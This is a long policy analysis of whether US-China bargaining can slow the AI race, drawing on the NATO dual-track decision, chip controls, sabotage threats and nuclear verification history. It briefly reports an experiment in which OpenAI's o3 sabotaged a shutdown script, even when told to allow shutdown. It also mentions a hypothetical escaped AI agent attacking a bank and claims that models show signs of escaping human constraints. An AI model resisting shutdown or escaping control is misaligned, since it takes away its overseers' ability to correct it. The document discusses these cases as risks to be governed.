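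But China had other reasons to talk. Anthropic's Mythos had just exposed serious weaknesses in the software that banks and other companies use, and Chinese banks presumably have weaknesses too. Beijing had also sent officials to discuss AI in 2024, though only to complain about chip controls. Bessent may be right that the lead helped, but the meeting alone doesn't show whether it did. Washington had also cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip. Bessent said he knew nothing about the approvals, so he probably hadn't planned to trade them for progress on AI safety.

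By 8 September he sounded less hopeful. "We can't pause," he said at a public event that day. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress points out that this leaves open what he would do if China agreed to cooperate. But if he was right both times, the American lead was enough to get China to talk but not to make it slow down.

Four days later Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace, and both governments rejected the idea. Trump wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). The same day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the American debate "fear-mongering". Each side suspected that the proposal would help the other. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*,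 notes that Chinese state media were calling it an American strategy to contain China.

The governments still talked. Bessent told Curi and Caputo (2026), in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, that the United States "remains the leader" and was open to discussing how to avoid shared risks. Bessent was due to meet the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York that weekend. Xi arrived in Washington a few days later, and the two presidents agreed there to set up the AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists these seventh. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for either side to use the channel.

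On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would also cover methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November, two days before leaders gathered in Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips. The new rules also restricted Chinese customers who rent computing power in data centres abroad.

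Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the summit he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of their meeting mentioned no specific safety mechanism.

Bessent announced one result, an agreement between the presidents that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than the 2024 promise, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it restricts how armed forces use AI and does not limit how capable models may become, and Bessent did not indicate how either side would check compliance.

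These meetings are a poor test of whether a lead can secure limits, because the United States never offered to limit anything, such as a model, a training run or computing power, in return for a Chinese concession. The absence of a deal on limits therefore doesn't show that a lead is useless in bargaining. Nor do the agreements that the two sides did reach show that it works, because a dialogue, an incident channel and human control of military AI all required China to give up very little, and Xi had been calling for cooperation and human control since at least July. Stronger evidence would be China giving up something important in exchange for an American concession, which had not happened by early December. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in the middle of the month.

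### How the proposals look from Beijing

Chinese commentators had a specific reason to see Amodei's proposal as a trap. In the essay that called for the industry to slow down, he also urged Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also called for a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese use of foreign data centres. If the whole plan had been carried out, American companies would have slowed down by choice and Chinese companies for lack of chips, so the Americans would have kept their lead.

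The state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Two days later, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the same newspaper, quoted Chinese experts who saw no real conflict between the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who did not. The experts said both groups wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance.

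A state newspaper is better evidence of what Beijing wants people to hear than of what its leaders believe. But the suspicion has some basis, since Amodei thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and several American proposals for a hedge combine safety talks with measures to keep China behind. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told The News International that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies and that it regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" (*Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026).

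Beijing had nevertheless hinted at terms before the September talks. Besides asking for proof that American rules would bind American companies, China's state broadcaster said in its post that negotiators should distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". It suggested that the two countries jointly test, and possibly regulate, capabilities that could cause serious harm. It also asked why Washington did not make its own companies submit to outside audits before demanding that China restrict its models.

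The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met the demand about its own companies. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. The Center's assessment may be too generous, since the federal government still keeps its framework for those models secret. Separating security from competition is the harder condition to meet, because a model that is good at finding software weaknesses is both a dangerous weapon and a valuable product. Each government could classify its own models as competition and the other's as a threat.

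Some Chinese writing on the danger is much more alarmed than the foreign ministry was in September. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay describes frontier models as already showing signs of escaping human constraints and warns that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), knew of no stronger warning of this kind in such an authoritative Chinese publication. Party officials read Qiushi for guidance, so the essay is harder to dismiss as a message for foreigners. But one essay doesn't commit the government to anything, and people who fear loss of control may still want their own country to develop the technology first.

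If Chinese leaders do share this fear, evidence that American labs are being careful may be more useful to offer them than the American lead. The Center for American Progress suspects that the party trusts its control over Chinese labs and worries more that an American lab will release something uncontrollable under pressure from competitors and investors. Washington could provide some of that evidence without giving up its lead, but it would be a weak bargaining tool because the United States needs careful labs whether or not China does anything in return.

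### Chip controls as a substitute for the missiles

Chip controls resemble the missiles more closely than a lead in AI does. The US government decides what China may buy, so it can offer to change the rules without asking its AI companies to stop work. It can also tighten or relax the controls in steps, as it did in May and November, which gives Beijing time to respond, as van Hooft and Ellison recommend. Stricter controls also create no build risk of their own.

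The United States and China have already traded export controls. In October 2025 China announced sweeping restrictions on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. After talks in Kuala Lumpur, China suspended them for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Xinhua reports that Trump and Xi endorsed an extension of the Kuala Lumpur results in September 2026. Washington is therefore willing to bargain with its controls, but it has used them to regain access to minerals and may have to make further concessions to get limits on AI as well.

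The main objection is that the controls lose their value as China learns to make its own chips, and that using the controls gives China more reason to learn. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own supply, and added that it was "probably many years behind". He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, the controls will keep some bargaining value for years. Dodge and Hochberg estimate that the main bottlenecks have a half-life of five to ten years. If bargaining value falls at the same rate, roughly a third to just over half of it would be left after eight years, the time between NATO's decision and the INF Treaty.

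Relaxing the controls is also hard to reverse, because Washington can withdraw a licence but can't take back a chip already in a Chinese data centre. If it sold chips in return for a promise to limit training runs, and China broke the promise, the chips would have helped China to break it. Trading access to rented computing power abroad would be safer, because the data centre's owner can cut it off. But a concession that Washington can cancel quickly is worth less to Beijing. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expected the November restrictions to strain relations.

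### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

The other substitute is a threat to attack the rival's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that no great power would let a rival build an AI that could dominate it. A threatened power would spy on the project, then secretly sabotage its training runs, and if necessary attack the data centres, first with cyberattacks and finally with bombs or missiles. Each side would know this and would therefore hold back from building such an AI. The paper calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction.

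As a bargaining tool, the threat of attack has some of the missiles' advantages. A government can withhold the attack if its rival stops, and nobody has to dismantle a model afterwards. It can also make the threat without building dangerous AI itself. But the threat is at least as useful to the country that is behind, which has more reason to carry it out. It might therefore strengthen China's position more than America's, and a larger American lead would give Beijing more reason to attack.

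The main objection is that a saboteur has to act before the dangerous system exists, whereas a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack. The saboteur must rely on what its spies think a data centre is doing. Even inspectors inside the building would find that hard to judge, as the problems of verification show. A government might attack a harmless project, or miss the dangerous one and attack too late.

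The United States faced a similar choice when China was developing nuclear weapons. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) describes how American officials considered destroying China's nuclear facilities before it could test a bomb. President Kennedy had his envoy sound out Khrushchev about the problem during the test ban talks of July 1963, but Khrushchev was not interested. A 1964 State Department study estimated that an attack would delay China by a few years at best, and concluded that a Chinese bomb would not be dangerous enough to justify the risks. China tested one that October.

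Supporters of the sabotage threat can fairly reply that a superintelligence would be far more dangerous than China's first bomb, and that a delay of even one year would matter much more in AI. But an attack can make the next project harder to find. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Saddam Hussein responded by starting a secret and much more determined weapons programme. Inspectors learned how far it had got only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

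## Which parts of the hedge survive, and what would they look like for AI?

A lead in AI is hard to trade away, and threatening to attack data centres is a risky substitute. Yet American officials, like NATO in 1979, can't tell whether their rival would keep a bargain. Some parts of NATO's answer to that problem never depended on missiles.

### Two tracks without a four-year deadline

Pursuing both tracks at once still makes sense. A government that prepares while it talks doesn't have to decide first whether Beijing is sincere, and it loses less time if the talks fail. But if it built frontier AI during the talks, it would face the risk of building it for as long as they lasted, so its arming track should consist of something else.

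A conditional offer with a deadline fits AI less well. Nobody knows when a lab will train a dangerous model, so a deadline four years away might come too late.

An offer can depend on an event instead. China Books Review's *Before parity*, published shortly before the May 2026 summit, proposes a "defensive catch-up period" whenever a new model is clearly more capable than any before it. The United States would ask China to promise the same restraint if a Chinese model overtook the American ones. Beijing might find this attractive, since it would gain time to repair its software now and would not have to hold back until it took the lead. But the catch-up period would start only once the model existed, so it would not reduce the danger of losing control during training.

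The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 began with a conditional offer. According to *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American defence research organisation CNA, the Soviet Union said on 31 March that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. The moratorium took hold seven months later, after many hurried tests. If governments announced a freeze on large training runs several months ahead, labs would have a similar reason to rush their runs, and would take the risks the freeze was meant to prevent.

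An offer on AI should therefore start almost immediately and last a few months, with both sides free to renew it. For example, Washington might offer to switch off the chips in certain American data centres for three months if Beijing did the same in China, since inspectors can already check whether the chips are off. Washington would first need clear legal power over the companies that own the American chips.

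### Insurance that does not require a race

A government also needs protection in case its rival cheats. Building the most capable models is one kind of protection, but four others carry less build risk.

**Securing models against theft.** A rival that steals a model gets the result of years of work with little effort, and may run the model with fewer precautions. Better security prevents this without making any model more capable. It also makes an American pause less risky, because a rival that can't copy American work has to make its own progress in the meantime. But it does not stop distillation, which needs only a model's outputs. It may also make Beijing more suspicious, since its spies will see less of what American labs are doing.

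**Defending against AI-enabled attacks.** In April 2026, as Dodge and Hochberg recount, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, one of them 27 years old. The company gave selected defenders access to the model first. Once they repair a flaw, no later Chinese model can exploit it, whichever country is ahead by then. China Books Review suggests offering to have Anthropic's engineers test important Chinese firms' software in return for Chinese restraint.

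Defence still leaves some build risk, because somebody had to build Mythos before anyone could use it to find the flaws. Other defences need no frontier model. Governments can stockpile protective masks and test sewage for new pathogens, which would help against a biological attack whether or not the attacker had used AI.

The main objection comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The researchers argue that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, will be cheap to carry out and impractical to defend against. Even where defenders eventually win, as they might in computer security, attackers could have the advantage at first. The researchers also think a superintelligence might invent weapons that nobody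 has prepared for.

**Safety research** is the only one of the four that can reduce the danger from a rival's own project, provided the rival learns of the results. The Center for American Progress thinks it could be worth publishing some research on alignment and control even if China published nothing. Chinese developers might then build the methods into open models that people use everywhere.

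Helping a rival in this way makes catastrophe less likely, but it also makes the rival more likely to succeed, which offsets part of the benefit. In the earlier example, a catastrophe is a loss of 100 and facing a racing rival unarmed is a loss of 40. If shared research cut the rival's build risk from 25% to 20%, a government that stayed out would avoid five points of expected loss from catastrophe but take on two points from the rival's greater chance of success, for a net gain of three.

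**Keeping compute in reserve.** A government could keep chips, electricity and skilled staff available without using them for the riskiest training. Meanwhile, the chips could run existing models for customers. On the assumptions used earlier for H100 chips, the Memphis data centre could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about two days, and one of 10²⁸ in a little over six months. A government that caught its rival cheating could therefore respond fairly quickly, as long as its researchers had kept up with the latest methods.

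The drawback is that a rival with a similar reserve could break an agreement just as quickly, which makes the agreement less stable. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would let countries keep their chips under inspection, and they acknowledge that this may make the "breakout time" too short for other countries to intervene. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the use of existing AI models.

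How much protection would these measures have to give before they were a better choice than building? Let *s* be the share of the loss *L* that they would prevent if the rival raced, and suppose for simplicity that they cost nothing and carry no build risk. Building prevents all of *L* but adds the risk of a second project. If the rival is certain to race, the other measures are better when:

(1 − *s*)*L* < *rC*

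With *L* at 40 and *C* at 100, as before, they must prevent at least these shares of the loss:

| Build risk *r* | Rival certain to race | Even chance that the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 90% |
| 10% | 75% | 47% |
| 25% | 38% | None, because building does not pay anyway |

If the build risk is 2%, these measures would have to be almost perfect to be better than building one's own frontier model. At 25%, fairly modest protection is enough. The table assumes the two projects' risks are independent. If they were fully correlated and the rival was certain to race, building would add no danger, and no partial protection would be as good as building.

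A government that relied on these measures would also miss the civilian benefits of more capable models, and it would have to notice a rival's cheating early enough to use its reserve. Most importantly, *s* may be close to zero against a superintelligence that can overpower any defence. People who expect AI to give its owner that kind of power have the best reason to distrust defensive insurance. But they should also worry more about losing control of such a system, and so should assign higher values to *C* and probably *r*.

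### Preparing verification before there is a treaty

NATO's ministers insisted on verifiable limits in 1979 without saying how anyone would check them. Scientists working on a nuclear test ban did much more to work that out in advance, so they are a better example for AI.

American, British and Soviet experts began discussing how to detect secret nuclear tests in 1958. Britain proposed a network of 160 to 170 monitoring posts, which nobody built. Console (2025), an Italian seismologist who took part in the later work, writes in *The GSE Story* that experts kept holding occasional meetings until 1973. Two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, then concluded that such meetings would never produce anything concrete.

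In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a permanent body, the Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both sides of the Cold War. Governments gave it the technical task of working out which seismic stations a monitoring network would need, how the stations would send their data, and how data centres would use the data to locate and identify tremors.

The Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts ran three large tests of its ideas. In 1984, stations sent summaries of the signals they had recorded, mostly over the network that weather services used. In 1991, they also sent full recordings over faster links. The third test, which began in January 1995, used a prototype international data centre in Virginia. The Group's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* puts the number of countries taking part at 60.

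These tests mainly used natural earthquakes, so countries could practise together without exposing weapons secrets. The Group also kept working when relations were bad, finishing its third report in March 1984 while the Soviet Union was boycotting the missile talks.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, and the organisation preparing for the treaty took over the monitoring system. Ringdal (1996), the Group's scientific secretary, wrote that seismic monitoring was the most developed of the treaty's four detection methods, largely because of the Group's work. The Group had made a ban possible to verify, but the treaty has still not entered into force because several countries have not ratified it.

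The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 was much faster. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited the size of underground tests, but disagreed about how to measure them. In 1987 specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories joined the diplomats in Geneva to settle the question. They proposed that each country explode a device at its own test site while both teams measured the explosion, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

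The two governments signed the agreement on 30 May 1988, and the teams carried out the explosions in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk in September. The 1974 treaty entered into force in 1990. *Back to the Future* (Mayhew 2021) calls the experiment the first concrete case of official cooperation between the two countries' laboratories on nuclear verification. But relations had already improved under Gorbachev, so the experiment shows how fast scientists can work once leaders want a result, and it isn't evidence that joint science can change leaders' minds.

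Private scientists sometimes went further than their governments. In July 1989 the American physicist Thomas Cochran and the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov staged tests in the Black Sea to see whether detectors could confirm that the Soviet cruiser *Slava* carried a nuclear weapon. As Arms Control Wonk's *Joint Verification Experiments* explains, the Reagan administration had opposed monitoring cruise missiles, in which the United States had a large advantage. Daley expects a similar problem with AI, because a country that thinks its lead could become permanent has little reason to join a monitoring scheme that would warn its rivals.

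The two decades that the Group of Scientific Experts took would be far too long for AI. Daley therefore recommends short rounds of testing that experts can keep revising, and thinks national or unofficial exercises could come first. In one such exercise, a team might hide a forbidden training run among ordinary work in a small data centre, and another team would try to find it. The data centre would use older chips and a public model, so, as with the earthquakes, nobody would have to reveal anything valuable.

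Some of this research has begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* cites the 1988 experiment and Project Vela, an American programme to detect nuclear tests, as models for work on pacing AI. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, describes a workshop where about 40 people from companies, universities and other organisations planned how to prepare verification for future agreements. This effort is very small compared with the Group's third test.

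Preparing verification is the part of the hedge with the strongest case for AI. It is worth doing whether or not Beijing is sincere, and it adds almost no build risk. It could also make the wait for an agreement much shorter. In the earlier calculation for the shortest timeline, cutting the average wait from 24 months to 6 raised the chance of reaching an agreement in time from 38% to 71%.

### Sharing safety technology with a rival

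The United States also shared the technology for permissive action links with the Soviet Union, to reduce the risk of an accidental or unauthorised Soviet launch, as RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes. These links are locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Earlier contact between American and Soviet experts made the sharing easier. American officials had no such history with China or Pakistan, and did not manage to cooperate with either on the locks.

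They also feared that if Pakistan had better control over its weapons, it would keep more of them ready to fire. Safer AI could similarly encourage armed forces to use it in more dangerous roles.

AI safety methods are also harder to separate from the technology they protect. Training a model on people's ratings makes it more useful as well as better behaved, whereas a lock does not make a warhead more powerful. RAND adds that developers could use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack, and that research into how models work has occasionally led to more efficient designs. It considers topics such as risk management and incident reporting safer to discuss.

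Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment is more willing to share technical methods. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he suggests that Americans should probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. That is a sensible rule, but nobody can yet measure safety precisely enough to apply it with confidence.

### Crisis communication and allies

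A channel for reporting incidents is the easiest part of Cold War practice to copy. If an American AI agent escaped during testing and attacked a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack by the US government. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, warns that governments might have very little time to work out whether such an attack was deliberate. Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University, suggests starting with named contacts in the relevant agencies. These contacts would also need quick access to company experts, who know far more about frontier models than governments do.

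Trump and Xi agreed to set up such a channel in September 2026. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals less likely to misread each other. She points out that the channel and the accompanying dialogue do not slow either country's AI development and involve no verification. They are still worth having because they require so little of either country, although the Center for American Progress concedes that earlier hotlines between Washington and Beijing have a mixed record.

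Xiao also advises both governments not to impose new technology restrictions just before a dialogue. He notes that Washington has been expanding sanctions and export controls while asking to discuss shared risks. A government that uses export controls as bargaining pressure will find this advice hard to follow.

Keeping allies together still matters, but for a different reason. In 1979 NATO needed European governments to accept missiles on their soil. For AI, the United States needs the Netherlands and Taiwan to help control the machines and factories that produce advanced chips. The US export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 were poorly suited to winning that help because they cut off users in allied countries along with everyone else. *Before parity* recommends lighter restrictions for institutions in allied countries.

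Allies may also ask for a say in decisions that put them at risk. A European parliament could refuse to host Pershing II missiles, but it has no vote on a training run in Memphis, even though a loss of control there could harm its citizens too. The Center for American Progress accepts that Washington should consult its partners before it seriously considers any joint testing or regulation with Beijing.

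### What current proposals keep

Sheehan calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would keep competing and take precautions in its own interest, whatever the other did. Officials would meet to exchange testing methods and judge how well the other side understood the dangers. Sheehan opposes relaxing US chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety, because he thinks a country that took precautions only as a concession would take them half-heartedly.

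This approach would survive a breakdown in talks, since neither country's precautions depend on the other's. But it doesn't limit the race. Two governments that both test their models carefully might still build something neither can control, and Sheehan accepts that the approach may not be enough.

The Center for American Progress went further in the five results it wanted from the September talks:

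1. An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns.
2. A narrow definition of a "genuine security threat" that would require both countries to slow development.
3. A regular working group on pacing.
4. A joint declaration that both countries should publish research on alignment and control.
5. A joint statement by the two presidents about loss of control.

The incident channel covers the first, and the new dialogue could become the third if the two governments agree to discuss pacing. The second would matter most because it could turn a general worry into a conditional promise to slow down.

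In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) want governments, AI companies and weapons experts to agree on restraint before armed forces come to depend on AI. In April 2026 they helped organise a conference of more than 100 people in Pacific Grove, California, near where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering. The organisers later published seven principles, one of which is that people must keep meaningful control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

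Several leading AI companies and some governments have endorsed the process, and the organisers plan a second conference for April 2027. Including the companies helps because governments do not own frontier AI. But the process focuses on nuclear and biological weapons, so it would not by itself limit the training of more capable models.

Supporters of an approach called "contain and verify" argue that winning the race to build powerful AI would not be enough to keep the United States safe, because China could later build one that could, for example, disrupt American control of nuclear weapons. Washington would therefore need to verify that China had stopped developing such AI, and China has the same interest in stopping the United States. If both will need such checks after a race, they might as well develop them now and use them to avoid the race.

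| Proposal | What it keeps from the hedge | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sheehan | Both tracks at once, regular contact | Conditional offers and binding limits |
| Center for American Progress | Regular contact, crisis communication, the start of a conditional limit | A deadline, a plan for what to do if China cheats |
| Lonergan | Crisis communication | Limits and verification |
| Shaw and colleagues | Preparation before a treaty, a broad coalition | Limits on frontier training |
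| Contain and verify | Mutual limits, early work on verification | A way to bring a reluctant leader to the table |

None of these proposals includes every element of NATO's policy. Most focus on the negotiating track and leave open how a government should protect itself if talks fail.

### The case for racing on

Dodge and Hochberg think a government should not offer restraint at all. They argue that if Washington and Beijing signed a limit on AI, American law would make American companies obey it, while the Communist Party could let Chinese companies ignore it. They add that China is behind in the most important areas, so a limit that only Americans observed would help it catch up.

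Dodge and Hochberg do not think that better inspections would solve this. Other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles between the world wars and did nothing effective to stop it. Democracies may similarly find reasons not to act on evidence of Chinese cheating. Dodge and Hochberg also have little faith in other forms of insurance, since they think "the best counter for a sophisticated AI is a better one". If they are right, a country that stops building the best models also loses its best defence.

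A supporter could add that a long lead is useful for safety. A country two years ahead can spend several months testing a dangerous model, while one level with its rival cannot. This is probably the strongest reason for someone who worries about loss of control to support racing. But the leader has to be willing to use its lead this way, and Bessent has said that America can't pause.

The argument is much weaker on build risk. In experiments that Dodge and Hochberg themselves cite, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when researchers had explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The experiments were artificial, but a faster race would not make an American model less likely to behave this way. Dodge and Hochberg conclude instead that keeping such models away from adversaries is especially important.

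The example of Versailles also supports hedging as much as racing. The democracies failed both to enforce the treaty and to arm in time. A government that secured its models and kept compute in reserve would be better prepared to respond to cheating than the democracies were.

### The case for halting first

Scher and colleagues take the opposite position in their November 2025 draft treaty, which calls for the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt before anyone builds a superintelligence. They think the halt may have to last for decades. They give three reasons for stopping early. Nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as how developers train new ones, which requires much more intrusive checks. And with each year of delay, more chips spread around the world and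 governments have more time to build secret facilities.

The treaty would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require permission and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is low, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as many operations. People could still use existing models. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. On the earlier assumptions, 16 such chips would take about 18 days to reach the lower limit and five years to reach the upper one.

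Better algorithms would soon make those limits ineffective, so the treaty would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and propose using interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to detect violations. If a country persisted in trying to build superintelligence, others could impose sanctions and eventually disrupt the project.

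The treaty relies on self-interest rather than goodwill. If superintelligence would probably kill everyone, including its builders, each government has a reason to stop building it, provided it can check that the others have stopped too. Scher and colleagues accept the treaty's drawbacks, including the loss of the American lead and of some beneficial AI, and think that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify them.

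Getting to the treaty is the difficult part. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up. They admit that neither government is worried enough to agree to a halt, so they propose to approach it in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency. Sheehan and the Center for American Progress recommend much the same first steps, but disagree with them about whether labs should keep building more capable models in the meantime.

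Racing and halting are each the right policy only under certain assumptions:

| | Keep racing | Halt first |
|---|---|---|
| Build risk | Low, or about the same whether or not the United States joins the race | High enough to outweigh the danger that somebody cheats |
| Verification | Inspectors would miss cheating, or governments would not act on what they found | Governments can find hidden chips and secret research before a forbidden project succeeds |
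| Time | The United States can stay ahead for as long as the danger lasts | Leaders can agree before anyone builds a superintelligence, and can keep the halt in place for years |

Joint tests could provide evidence fairly soon on whether verification works. If teams repeatedly found hidden training runs in time to stop them, one of the main arguments for racing would become much weaker. A halt would be hard to trust if the teams kept missing such runs.
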